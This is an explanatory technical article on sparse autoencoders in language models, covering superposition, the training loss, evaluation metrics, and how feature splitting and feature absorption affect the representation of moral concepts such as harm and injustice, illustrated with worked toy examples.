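# Feature splitting, feature absorption and missing features for moral concepts in sparse autoencoders

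## Sparse autoencoders, dictionary size and moral concepts

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts that people can inspect. Each part, called a feature, is active on some pieces of text and inactive on the rest. An SAE's features make up its dictionary. Researchers choose the dictionary's size before training, and sizes range from a few hundred features to tens of millions.

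People who study how language models handle moral matters would like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary to contain one feature for harm and another for injustice. What they find depends heavily on the dictionary's size. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature can split into narrower ones or stop firing on some cases it should cover, and some concepts may never get a feature. Researchers have measured these effects mostly on concepts with clear labels, such as the first letter of a word, and much less often on moral concepts.

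### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each layer, it has an activation vector for every token, which is a list of numbers, often a few thousand long. Some papers call this vector the hidden state or residual stream. Later layers receive these vectors and not the text, so if the model has detected that a sentence describes a theft, the vectors must contain that information.

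The simplest way to look for it is to check the numbers one at a time, but this mostly fails. In a small one-layer model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (*Towards Monosemanticity*, 2023) found a single neuron (one coordinate of the vector at the place in the layer they studied) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation. Suppose a model stores each concept as a direction in the space of activation vectors, so that the vector for a sentence is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present in it. A space of *n* dimensions can fit only *n* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A model can therefore represent far more concepts than it has neurons, which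 is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, every concept whose direction overlaps with its direction looks faintly present too.

A network can store more concepts than it has dimensions with little error when the concepts are rare. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five properties through a two-dimensional bottleneck. When the properties were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

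A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, gives an even smaller example. A model can store two concepts in a single number by adding 1 if the first is present and subtracting 1 if the second is. A positive result then indicates the first concept, and a negative result the second. This fails only when both are present, because the sum is 0 and neither is detected. If each concept independently appears in 1 text in 100, both appear together in only 1 text in 10,000. But harm and injustice are presumably not independent. They probably appear in the same sentence far more often than chance predicts, so a model that stored them this way would often make the error.

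These are toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real ones. The evidence from trained language models is suggestive. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which a sum of three neurons detected one compound word almost perfectly, though such neurons also responded to unrelated phrases. The researchers interpreted this as superposition but did not try to show that the model represented more concepts than it had neurons.

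### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If the superposition account is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and nobody has the list. An SAE tries to learn it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the equations in a form that is easy to read. Write *x* for the activation vector and *F* for the dictionary size. The encoder computes one number for each feature *i*:

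$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. So each feature has a detector direction $w_i$ and a threshold set by $b_i$, and it fires only when *x* points far enough along $w_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the features that fired:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the decoder direction, which feature *i* adds to the sum, and $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant offset. Because $w_i$ and $d_i$ are separate, the condition under which a feature fires may not match the content it contributes. This mismatch is the source of much of the trouble with general concepts.

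Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\right]$$

The first term, the reconstruction term, penalizes the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The SAE therefore learns features for directions along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not those directions matter to what the model does. Shi and colleagues report an SAE that used 593 features for the neighbourhood of one high-variance direction that had almost no effect on the model's output after the first token.

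The sparsity term, weighted by λ, rewards explanations that use few features at low strength. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues for using SAEs to discover unknowns, gives the intuition: a whole dataset may span many concepts, while any one text contains only a few. (The factor $\|d_i\|$ closes a loophole. Without it, training could halve every $f_i$, double every $d_i$ and pay half the penalty for the same reconstruction.)

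Suppose a feature's decoder direction has length 1 and is at right angles to every other active direction, and let *a* be the amount of that direction in *x*. Firing at strength *f* contributes a reconstruction error of $(a-f)^2$ and a sparsity penalty of $\lambda f$ to the loss. Their sum is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$ if *a* is greater than $\lambda/2$, and at $f = 0$ otherwise. With λ = 5, the value that Templeton and colleagues used, the feature fires at 7.5 when *a* is 10 and doesn't fire when *a* is 2. A feature for unfairness could therefore fail to fire on a sentence that only faintly suggests it.

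Neither the reconstruction error nor the sparsity penalty rewards features for matching the words people use. Suppose the model stores "harm" and "deception" at right angles, and a sentence about fraud carries both at strength 1. Two separate features incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points midway between them and fires at √2 reconstructs the same vector for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty therefore favors the combined feature, though whether training produces it depends on how often harm occurs without deception and how many features are free.

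The L1 penalty in the equation above is one of several ways to enforce sparsity. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps only the *k* strongest features on each token, and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, leaves values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active features instead of their strength.

### Measuring a dictionary

Dictionary size, or width, is *F* in the equations. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512-neuron layer, and the largest of the three that Templeton and colleagues trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has about 34 million. Researchers choose the size, so it does not measure how many concepts the model holds, or even how many of the features work, since some are dead. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts a feature as dead if it does not fire for 10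 million tokens, and its training recipe held the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features. Without countermeasures, the share can reach 90% in very wide dictionaries, according to Shi and colleagues.

L0 is the average number of features active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. Reconstruction error is the part of *x* that the SAE fails to rebuild. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), the paper on JumpReLU SAEs, measures it in two ways. The fraction of variance unexplained divides the SAE's squared error by the squared error of always guessing the average vector. Delta LM loss is how much worse the model predicts the next token when the rebuilt vector replaces *x*. Both are averages over all text, so an SAE could fail to rebuild any moral content with little effect on either measure.

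Researchers can test whether a concept is readable from a model's activations by training a linear probe on labelled examples. The probe is a classifier that uses a learned weighted sum of the activation vector's coordinates to predict whether the concept is present. High accuracy means the concept is readable, but doesn't prove that the model uses it, because many properties are readable this way even in randomly initialised networks. A probe can also fail on a concept the model does store, since some concepts require a nonlinear classifier. A *k*-sparse probe is a linear probe that may use only *k* features of the dictionary. With *k* = 1, it tests the best single feature.

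The scores come from ordinary classification. Suppose a test set has 10,000 sentences, of which 1,000 describe harm, and a candidate "harm" feature fires on 310 sentences, 300 of them about harm.

- Precision is the share of firings that are correct: 300/310, or 0.97.
- Recall is the share of true cases that the feature catches: 300/1,000, or 0.30.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which comes to 0.46 here.
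- AUROC is the chance that a random harm sentence gets a higher score than a random other sentence, with ties counting half. It comes to about 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Accuracy would be 93%, but a feature that never fired would score 90%. Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly, which shows only its precision. Anyone who read the top fifty examples of this feature would very likely see fifty descriptions of harm, label it "harm" and not know that it misses 700 cases.

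### Why moral concepts are a hard case

The first letter of a word is a good test concept because the labels follow from a rule. When Templeton and colleagues counted which concepts had features, they used only concepts that a single word expresses unambiguously, such as chemical elements and cities. Harm is harder to label. It covers a broken arm, a drained bank account and a ruined reputation, and people disagree about whether it covers an insult. Injustice is harder still, since two readers can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree on whether it is unjust. Neither concept has a settled list of parts, so there is no settled answer to how many features either should have.

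Context also matters more for moral concepts. Stealing is usually wrong, but stealing medicine for a dying child is arguably right. A text can also describe a wrong without being part of one. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception in Claude 3 Sonnet, but warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. A feature that fires on news reports of assault and one that fires on a request for help with an assault could both reasonably be labeled "harm".

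Moral content also occurs alongside other kinds of content, and Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tried to separate them in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. In some pairs the difference is moral (harm, fairness, honesty, consent, property or loyalty). In others it concerns prudence, manners, taste or evidence, or simply how good a thing is. They showed each pair with and without the word "morally" at the end. Five annotators rated the pairs, and 9 of the 89 that the researchers had written as moral failed the agreement rule.

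The 14 dictionaries, which cover seven Llama and Qwen models, contained features that separated moral from neutral prompts. Most of these features detected the word "morally" or "ethically" and responded much less to what the phrase was about. When the prompts included the cue word, 12 of the 14 dictionaries had more features that separated moral pairs from other norms than features that separated one kind of norm from another. Without the cue word, only 3 did. The search may have favoured such features because its moral prompts all ended in "is morally", so the result is stronger evidence of a problem with how people find moral features than of what the dictionaries contain. The models themselves could distinguish the categories: when asked what kind of matter a phrase described, they gave the highest probability to the annotators' category 81 to 92% of the time.

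The overlap with plain good and bad is harder to remove. Liga and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Without the cue word, the heads they had identified as moral carried the same share of the effect when something good or bad simply happened to a person as when the phrase judged someone's manners or prudence. This finding is about heads, not SAE features, but it suggests that a search for "harm" could easily return a feature for misfortune.

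### Four things that can happen to a concept

Ideally, the dictionary has one feature for a given moral concept. A "harm" feature would fire on text about a broken arm or a drained bank account but not on neutral text, and would have high precision and recall. An "injustice" feature would fire on a description of a wrongful conviction even if the word "unjust" never appears.

The concept may instead be spread over several features. The dictionary might have separate features for physical injury, fraud and neglect, or, in the case of injustice, for wrongful convictions and unequal pay. Each is precise but has poor recall for the broad concept. The feature in the worked example, with its recall of 0.30, could be one of these. A *k*-sparse probe can test this. If adding two more features raises recall from 0.30 to 0.90, the concept is split across the three features.

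A feature that misses one kind of case is harder to spot. Suppose a "harm" feature fires on 910 sentences in the same test set and 900 of them are correct. Precision is 0.99, recall 0.90 and F1 0.94, and most people would accept it as a harm feature. But the 100 sentences it misses may include every poisoning in the set, so that recall on poisoning is zero. This can happen through absorption, where a narrower feature (here, for poisoning) fires in place of the general one, and its decoder direction includes the "harm" component as well as its own. An injustice feature might similarly fail to fire on exactly the cases of racial discrimination, which are central examples of the concept.

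Finally, there may be no feature, alone or in a small group, that tracks the concept, although a linear probe easily reads it from the activations. The comparison with the probe matters because a concept's absence from the dictionary is a failure of the dictionary only if the model represents the concept. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess-playing models in which the experimenters knew the true state of the board. Linear probes recovered the board properties with a score of 0.98 and the best dictionaries reached 0.48, so the dictionaries had lost much of the information in the activations. But the probes did poorly on 6 of 15 strategy concepts, the same ones on which the dictionaries did worst. Injustice could resemble either the board properties or these six strategy concepts. With moral labels, a probe could also fail because the annotators did not agree on what they were labelling.

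## Feature splitting: one concept becomes several features

Feature splitting happens when several narrower features in a larger dictionary take the place of one feature in a smaller dictionary trained on the same activations. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it with sets. Treat each feature as the set of cases it covers. A broad feature θ has split into θ₁, …, θᵣ if

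$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r \quad \text{and} \quad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

The narrow features together cover what the broad one covered, and they barely overlap. If a "harm" feature split cleanly, every sentence about harm would still activate some feature, but no single feature would fire on all of them. (In absorption, by contrast, the broad feature survives.)

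### Splits that researchers have found

Bricken and colleagues described splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several sizes on one small model. Their dictionary of 512 features had a single feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary of 4,096 features had three. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The researchers couldn't make sense of the third until they decoded the strings it fired on and found ordinary text. The dictionary of 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

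The digit feature probably exists because the model's tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token. A token made of digits is therefore never followed by another one, which helps the model predict what comes next. This split follows a difference in what the model should predict, and a person dividing up the concept of base64 would be unlikely to think of it.

Other features split by subject. The smallest dictionary had a feature for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". In the dictionary of 16,384 features, a version for machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for abstract algebra raised that of "quotient" and "subgroup". Features at one size could both split and merge to form the features at the next, so a narrower feature did not always come from a single broader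 one.

Templeton and colleagues found the same thing in Claude 3 Sonnet. A "San Francisco" feature in the dictionary with 1 million features became two features at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, and subtracting the reported dead share leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working features. In this one example, the number of San Francisco features grew roughly in proportion to the number of working features.

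Some new features did not come from a split. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features near the San Francisco features, and the smallest dictionary had nothing like them there.

The closest Templeton and colleagues come to a moral example is the neighbourhood of an "inner conflict" feature in their 1-million-feature dictionary. In one part of it, features about balancing tradeoffs sit close to features about opposing principles and legal conflict, while features about emotional struggle, reluctance and guilt sit further away. This division looks morally interesting, since being torn between two duties is different from feeling guilty about what you did, though they say the neighbourhood does not separate into clean clusters. The example shows that features with related moral themes lie near one another, but not that a single feature split into them, because they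 do not count these features by dictionary size, as they do for San Francisco.

### Why the training loss favours splitting

Suppose that every sentence about harm contains a general "harm" direction at strength 3 and a direction for the kind of harm at strength 2. The kind is injury, fraud or neglect, each a third of the time, and the four directions are at right angles to each other. The table gives the loss per sentence for three dictionaries, with λ = 1 and every feature firing at full strength.

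| Dictionary | Features active | Squared error | Sparsity penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One "harm" feature | 1 | 2.67 | 3.21 | 5.88 |
| "Harm", plus a feature for each kind | 2 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| "Injury", "fraud" and "neglect", each with the general direction built in | 1 | 0 | 3.61 | 3.61 |

If the dictionary has only one feature for harm, the error is lowest when that feature points at the average harm sentence, though some error remains. With three features, the dictionary can use the bottom row. Most people would organize the concept like the middle row, which has four features, but training favors the bottom row because the middle row needs two features to fire on every sentence. The general "harm" feature therefore disappears, even though the general direction is present in every one of these sentences.

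A split is therefore weak evidence of how the language model itself organizes a concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that splitting does not show that networks fail to encode hierarchies, because dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies".

A larger dictionary can also combine unrelated concepts into one feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. By the same logic, a large enough dictionary might have a feature for fraud against the elderly but none for fraud in general.

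A dictionary can also split a concept in ways that mean nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The SAEs they trained tended to "over-split" what looked like a single concept into many features, and they reproduced the effect in toy models. Shi and colleagues point out that an SAE can score well on the usual evaluations while dividing one of the network's features into several, so such splits can go unnoticed.

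Over-splitting can happen even to a concept with only two values, such as which of two names came first. Suppose each activation vector is one of two perpendicular unit vectors plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 100 dimensions, and the dictionary may use only one feature per activation vector. The best dictionary of two features leaves a squared error of about 0.99. A dictionary of 1,000 features can hold 500 copies of each unit vector, each tilted in a different random direction. The copy whose tilt best matches the noise fires, which reduces the error to about 0.90, even though the differences among the 500 copies don't correspond to anything.

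### Counting splits with a k-sparse probe

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, turned splitting into a number. Their concepts were the first letters of words, and most of their experiments used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its small model Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, the method goes as follows:

1. Run the SAE on labelled tokens and record how strongly each feature fires. Keep 20% of the tokens for testing.
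2. Train a probe on all the features, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights toward zero. Rank the features by the size of their weights.
3. Train a new probe on the top feature alone and compute its F1 on the test tokens. Repeat with the top two features, the top three, and so on up to 15.
4. Whenever going from *k* to *k* + 1 features raises F1 by more than 0.03, count a split.

In one dictionary with about 16,000 features, two features matched the letter L. One fired on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and the other on tokens that start with an upper-case "L". F1 jumped when the probe used two features instead of one, so this counted as a split. For the letter N, F1 stayed roughly flat. The researchers set the threshold for a split at an F1 increase of 0.03 after looking at clear cases like L, where the increase was between 0.05 and 0.1. They also found more splits in sparser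 dictionaries, as one would expect if the pressure to use few features causes splitting.

In a hypothetical example of the method applied to harm, again with invented numbers, 1,000 of the 10,000 test sentences describe harm, and the dictionary has separate features for injury, fraud and neglect.

| Features in the probe | Firings | Correct firings | F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 310 | 300 | 0.46 | |
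| + fraud | 620 | 600 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| + neglect | 930 | 900 | 0.93 | 0.19 |
| + the next best feature | 945 | 910 | 0.94 | 0.003 |

The first two gains pass the threshold and the third doesn't, so the method would count harm as split across three features. To show that the dictionary's size caused the split, a researcher would have to repeat the test on a smaller dictionary and find a single feature that scores well at *k* = 1.

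The method can miss rare kinds of harm. Suppose only 30 of the 1,000 harm sentences are about neglect, and the injury and fraud features together fire 990 times and are right 960 times. Their combined F1 is 0.965. Adding a neglect feature that is right 29 times out of 30 raises it to 0.979. That gain of 0.014 is under the threshold, so the method would count only two features for harm and leave out the neglect feature.

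It can also count a feature unrelated to harm. If the harm sentences came from news reports and the others came from recipes, a feature for the word "police" could easily raise F1 by more than 0.03. This is a small problem for first letters, because a program can label every token in the vocabulary. For moral concepts such as harmful intent, which researchers have studied with *k*-sparse probes, the result is reliable only if the comparison texts are well chosen.

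### Stitching

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, which, unlike a *k*-sparse probe, needs no labels. It tests whether the extra features of a larger dictionary carry information that a smaller one lacks. The method moves features from the larger dictionary into the smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error.

In the earlier example, the dictionary with a single "harm" feature leaves a squared error of 2.67 on a sentence about fraud. Adding the "fraud" feature from the larger dictionary raises the error to 10.33, because the general harm direction is then added twice. Replacing the "harm" feature with the three narrow features lowers the error to 0. By contrast, adding a feature for earthquakes would reduce the error on sentences about earthquakes, because nothing in the small dictionary overlaps with it.

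Trying every combination of features would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues compared each decoder direction in the larger dictionary with every one in the smaller dictionary and kept the highest cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). They call a feature novel if this similarity is below a threshold, and a reconstruction feature otherwise. They used a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 small, where they trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, and 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries.

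They then turned the GPT-2 dictionary with 768 features into the one with 1,536, then 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288. At each stage they first added the novel features, which raised L0, and then swapped groups of old features for the matching reconstruction features, which lowered L0 on average. Both steps reduced the reconstruction error on average. So the larger dictionaries added information and also represented the old information with fewer active features.

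Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had low similarity to every feature in the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smallest dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this feature fires, the smallest dictionary's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The second-smallest dictionary's error also rises on that text, but by half as much.

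If 657 features are novel, about 880 are left to cover what the original 768 covered. Most of the capacity added in this first doubling therefore seems to have gone to new material, and fairly little to splitting.

That conclusion depends on the threshold. In the harm example, the "fraud" direction has a similarity of 0.89 to the old "harm" direction, so stitching would correctly treat it as a redivision. But if the general harm direction had strength 1 instead of 3, the similarity would be 0.68. At a threshold of 0.7, "fraud" would then count as novel, even though the old feature already fired on every fraud sentence. Stitching could therefore miss a split in a moral concept that contributes little to each activation vector compared with the specific content. Leask and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting their own data and call the rule a heuristic.

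### Meta-SAEs and the idea of one correct size

Some reconstruction features were similar to several features in the smaller dictionary at once, as a "blue square" feature would be to "blue" and "square". To test whether large dictionaries contain many such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It learned 2,304 meta-features and used an average of about four to describe each direction.

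The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system broke down into ones for mobile phones, operating systems and, more surprisingly, Californian cities. To test whether the meta-feature descriptions were meaningful, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini those for one feature and asked it to pick that feature from a list of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 random features, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

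The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the large dictionary's feature directions only slightly worse. This suggests that many features in the large dictionary are combinations of features found in a small one.

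The paper argues from these results that SAEs don't find *canonical units*, a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature can be broken into smaller ones). Stitching shows that small dictionaries aren't complete, and meta-SAEs show that the features in large ones often aren't atomic. Since no dictionary size gives the correct list of features, the paper recommends trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

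Bricken and colleagues conjectured that dictionary learning would return an idealized set of features if the dictionary could be unlimited in size, and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set. The colour and shape example is a problem for this conjecture if the idealized set is supposed to consist of basic concepts, because an unlimited dictionary would have room for "blue square". A weaker version could still hold, in which the learned features stabilize as the dictionary grows but are combinations of basic concepts.

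The evidence against atomic features is limited. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so almost half of what distinguishes the Einstein feature from others may not come from components such as scientists and Germany. Leask and colleagues studied two small language models and say that their work doesn't cover very large dictionaries like those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

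The number of features a model has for a moral concept such as harm is defined only relative to a particular SAE dictionary. A meta-SAE might still recover the general concept. If the features for injury, fraud and neglect each include the general harm direction, as in the bottom row of the first table, this second SAE could learn a separate meta-feature for it.

### Moral lines or topical lines

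When a moral concept splits, the resulting features may or may not match distinctions that moral philosophers draw. Injustice could split by the standard violated, such as equality (people should get the same) or proportionality (people should get what they deserve). It could instead split by subject, into courts, wages and discrimination. A feature labelled "discrimination" would not by itself show which kind of split had occurred, because discrimination is both a common news topic and a violation of equality.

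Telling these apart takes examples that cross the two divisions. The sentences below are invented.

| | Violates equality | Violates proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A judge hears one side for an hour and the other for five minutes. | A shoplifter gets a longer sentence than a murderer. |
| Wages | A firm pays a bonus to every team except the night shift. | Someone who did no work gets the same bonus as the person who did all of it. |
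| Schools | A school gives textbooks to half of its pupils. | A pupil who copied gets the same grade as the pupil she copied from. |

A topical feature would fire across a row, a feature for a moral standard would fire down a column, and a general injustice feature would fire in all six cells. A feature could also fire in only one cell, such as disproportionate sentences in court, and the coloured shapes example gives some reason to expect such features in very large dictionaries.

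Each sentence would also need a fair counterpart that differs by a word or two. Otherwise, a feature that responds to any mention of courts could be mistaken for a feature for injustice in court. Liga and colleagues built their moral pairs this way and hid each pair's category from the annotators. They found that most "moral" features detect the word "morally", which is a good reason to keep words such as "unfair" and "deserve" out of the sentences.

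My guess would be a poor substitute for the experiment, but the known cases point toward topics.

The loss rewards features for capturing whatever varies most in the activations, and the splits that Bricken and colleagues describe in mathematical writing line up with which words are likely to come next. A dictionary therefore gains less by separating equality from proportionality, which mostly share a vocabulary, than by separating text about courts from text about wages, where the vocabularies are very different. This is an inference from non-moral text.

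Some evidence suggests that dictionaries can contain moral distinctions. Liga and colleagues report that, in some models, removing the features or neurons that separate moral pairs from pairs about other norms weakened the model's moral preference by 5 to 10%. But this result concerns the distinction between morality and other norms, and the features that injustice splits into could still differ only by topic.

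A direct test of splitting would follow one moral concept through dictionaries of increasing size, using a crossed set of sentences at each step. No published study seems to do this, though one could easily go unnoticed in a literature this large. Researchers have described splits in most detail for base64, mathematical prose, a city and a letter of the alphabet. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer by matching SAE features to moral categories such as care and fairness, but finding a fairness feature in one dictionary doesn't show what would happen to it in a larger one.

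### Does splitting matter?

Chanin and colleagues think that splits like the one for L are not necessarily a problem. Both features are easy to identify, and whether someone prefers one feature for the letter or two may depend on the task. Similarly, a content filter might do better with separate harm features for fraud and injury, since they call for different responses, and anyone who wants the general concept can add the features together. Researchers can also learn from splitting, as they did when the third base64 feature turned out to track encoded text.

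Adding up the split features works if someone knows what all of them are. The letter L has only two cases, upper and lower, so anyone can check that nothing is missing, but nobody has a complete list of the kinds of injustice. A researcher who adds up the features for wrongful convictions, unequal pay and racial discrimination will miss a feature for unfair inheritance unless the test set includes inheritance, and even then the gain in F1 might be too small to notice. Labelled examples of every kind would solve this, but it would then be simpler to train a linear probe directly on the activations.

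Splitting causes more trouble when researchers intervene on a model. If they switch off the "fraud" feature to test whether the model relies on the concept of harm, the injury and neglect features still carry the general harm direction on other sentences. Harm could then look unimportant because the researchers removed only one of its three features.

Over-splitting is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that splitting is harmless. In the calculation with 1,000 features, the concept has only two values, but it is split into pieces with no separate meanings that anyone could identify. If injustice were spread over ten features in this way, reading them one at a time would not reveal it. A researcher who finds no "injustice" feature in a large dictionary and concludes that the dictionary doesn't represent injustice could therefore be wrong. To find out, the researcher would need a *k*-sparse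 probe with a fairly large *k*.

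## Feature absorption: a general feature fails to fire

In the earlier example, "harm" split into injury, fraud and neglect. Those three features covered every harm sentence, so the general feature disappeared. Most moral concepts, though, include cases that the specific features don't cover. If some harm sentences aren't about injury, fraud or neglect, the dictionary still needs a general "harm" feature for them. That feature may then fire only on those sentences, and not on ones about injury, fraud or neglect.

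Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They define it for concepts that form a hierarchy, in which a general concept (the parent) is present whenever a narrower one (the child) is. For example, "starts with S" is a parent of "the word *short*", because *short* starts with S. In absorption, the child's feature includes both its own direction and the parent's, and the parent's feature does not fire on the child's cases.

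### Wrongdoing and theft

Suppose a model stores "wrongdoing" and "theft" as directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Wrongdoing is present on 25% of tokens and theft on 5%, and every theft token is also a wrongdoing token. (Real text contains far less wrongdoing, but these frequencies match a toy experiment described below.)

A dictionary with two features can reconstruct these activation vectors perfectly in two ways. In the first, each concept has its own feature, and both features fire on theft. In the second, the theft feature's decoder direction points midway between the two concepts, so it restores both when it fires at √2, and the wrongdoing feature only has to fire on the other 20% of tokens.

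| | One feature per concept | Theft feature absorbs wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrongdoing" fires on | 25% of tokens | 20% of tokens |
| "Theft" fires on | 5% of tokens | 5% of tokens |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| L1 cost (before multiplying by λ) | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.271 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Recall of the "wrongdoing" feature | 100% | 80% |

Both dictionaries reconstruct perfectly, but the absorbing one has a smaller sparsity penalty, so its loss is lower for any positive λ. The absorbing dictionary's wrongdoing feature fires only on wrongdoing, so reading the feature's strongest examples would not reveal that it misses thefts.

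The reconstruction still contains the information about wrongdoing, so a linear probe trained on the reconstructed vectors would detect wrongdoing on every theft token. As with splitting, switching off the "wrongdoing" feature would not remove the concept, because the concept's direction remains on those tokens.

### A larger dictionary has more holes

Now suppose there are five main kinds of wrongdoing (theft, fraud, assault, bribery and perjury), each present on 4% of tokens, and no token contains more than one. Another 5% of tokens contain other kinds of wrongdoing. The table shows what happens as the dictionary gains features for the five main kinds, if each new feature absorbs the wrongdoing direction. The error is the average squared error per token.

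| Features for kinds of wrongdoing | L0 with absorption | L0 without absorption | Error | Recall of "wrongdoing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 | 20% |

With absorption, the dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately without using more active features per token. A penalty on the number of active features, as in a JumpReLU SAE, therefore doesn't increase when the new features are added. Judged only by L0 and reconstruction error, the SAE would steadily improve while recall for wrongdoing fell from 100% to 20%.

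By the last row, the "wrongdoing" feature fires only on wrongs that have no feature of their own. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes absorption as splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". Features for common, distinctive kinds of wrongdoing improve a dictionary most, so the general feature would probably stop firing on those kinds first. These are also the examples most people would use to explain wrongdoing.

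### Why the loss favors absorption

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss for a family of dictionaries that runs smoothly from no absorption to complete absorption. Let *p* be the parent's direction and *c* the child's, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder and decoder directions are

$$w_p = p - \delta c, \quad d_p = p, \qquad w_c = c, \quad d_c = c + \delta p$$

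When only the parent is present, the parent's feature fires at 1 and rebuilds *p*. When both are present, the parent's feature fires at $(p - \delta c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - \delta$ and the child's fires at 1. The rebuilt vector is then

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$$

which is correct for every δ. The sum of the two activations, averaged over all tokens, is

$$P_{\text{both}}\,(2 - \delta) + P_{\text{parent only}}$$

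This falls as δ rises, at a rate equal to the share of tokens on which both concepts are present. In the theft example, it drops from 0.30 to 0.25. Since reconstruction never gets worse, training to reduce the sparsity penalty pushes δ toward 1.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares dictionaries within only one family, so it doesn't show that the best possible dictionary absorbs. The proof also ignores the length of the decoder directions, and $d_c$ gets longer as δ rises. Templeton and colleagues used a loss that penalizes this length. Under that loss, the penalty on a theft token is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1. It still falls throughout, so the conclusion holds.

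*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a more general result about which features an optimal dictionary can contain, regardless of how the data was produced. It implies that an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that is active only when another feature is active, unless the two point in exactly the same direction. For example, a dictionary is not optimal if it has a "dog" feature that fires on every dog and a "labrador" feature that points in a different direction.

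In the theft example, theft never occurs without wrongdoing, so a dictionary can move part of the wrongdoing direction into the theft feature, and that part never needs to be subtracted. If some thefts occurred without wrongdoing, the added part would be an error on those tokens, and no feature could cancel it by firing negatively.

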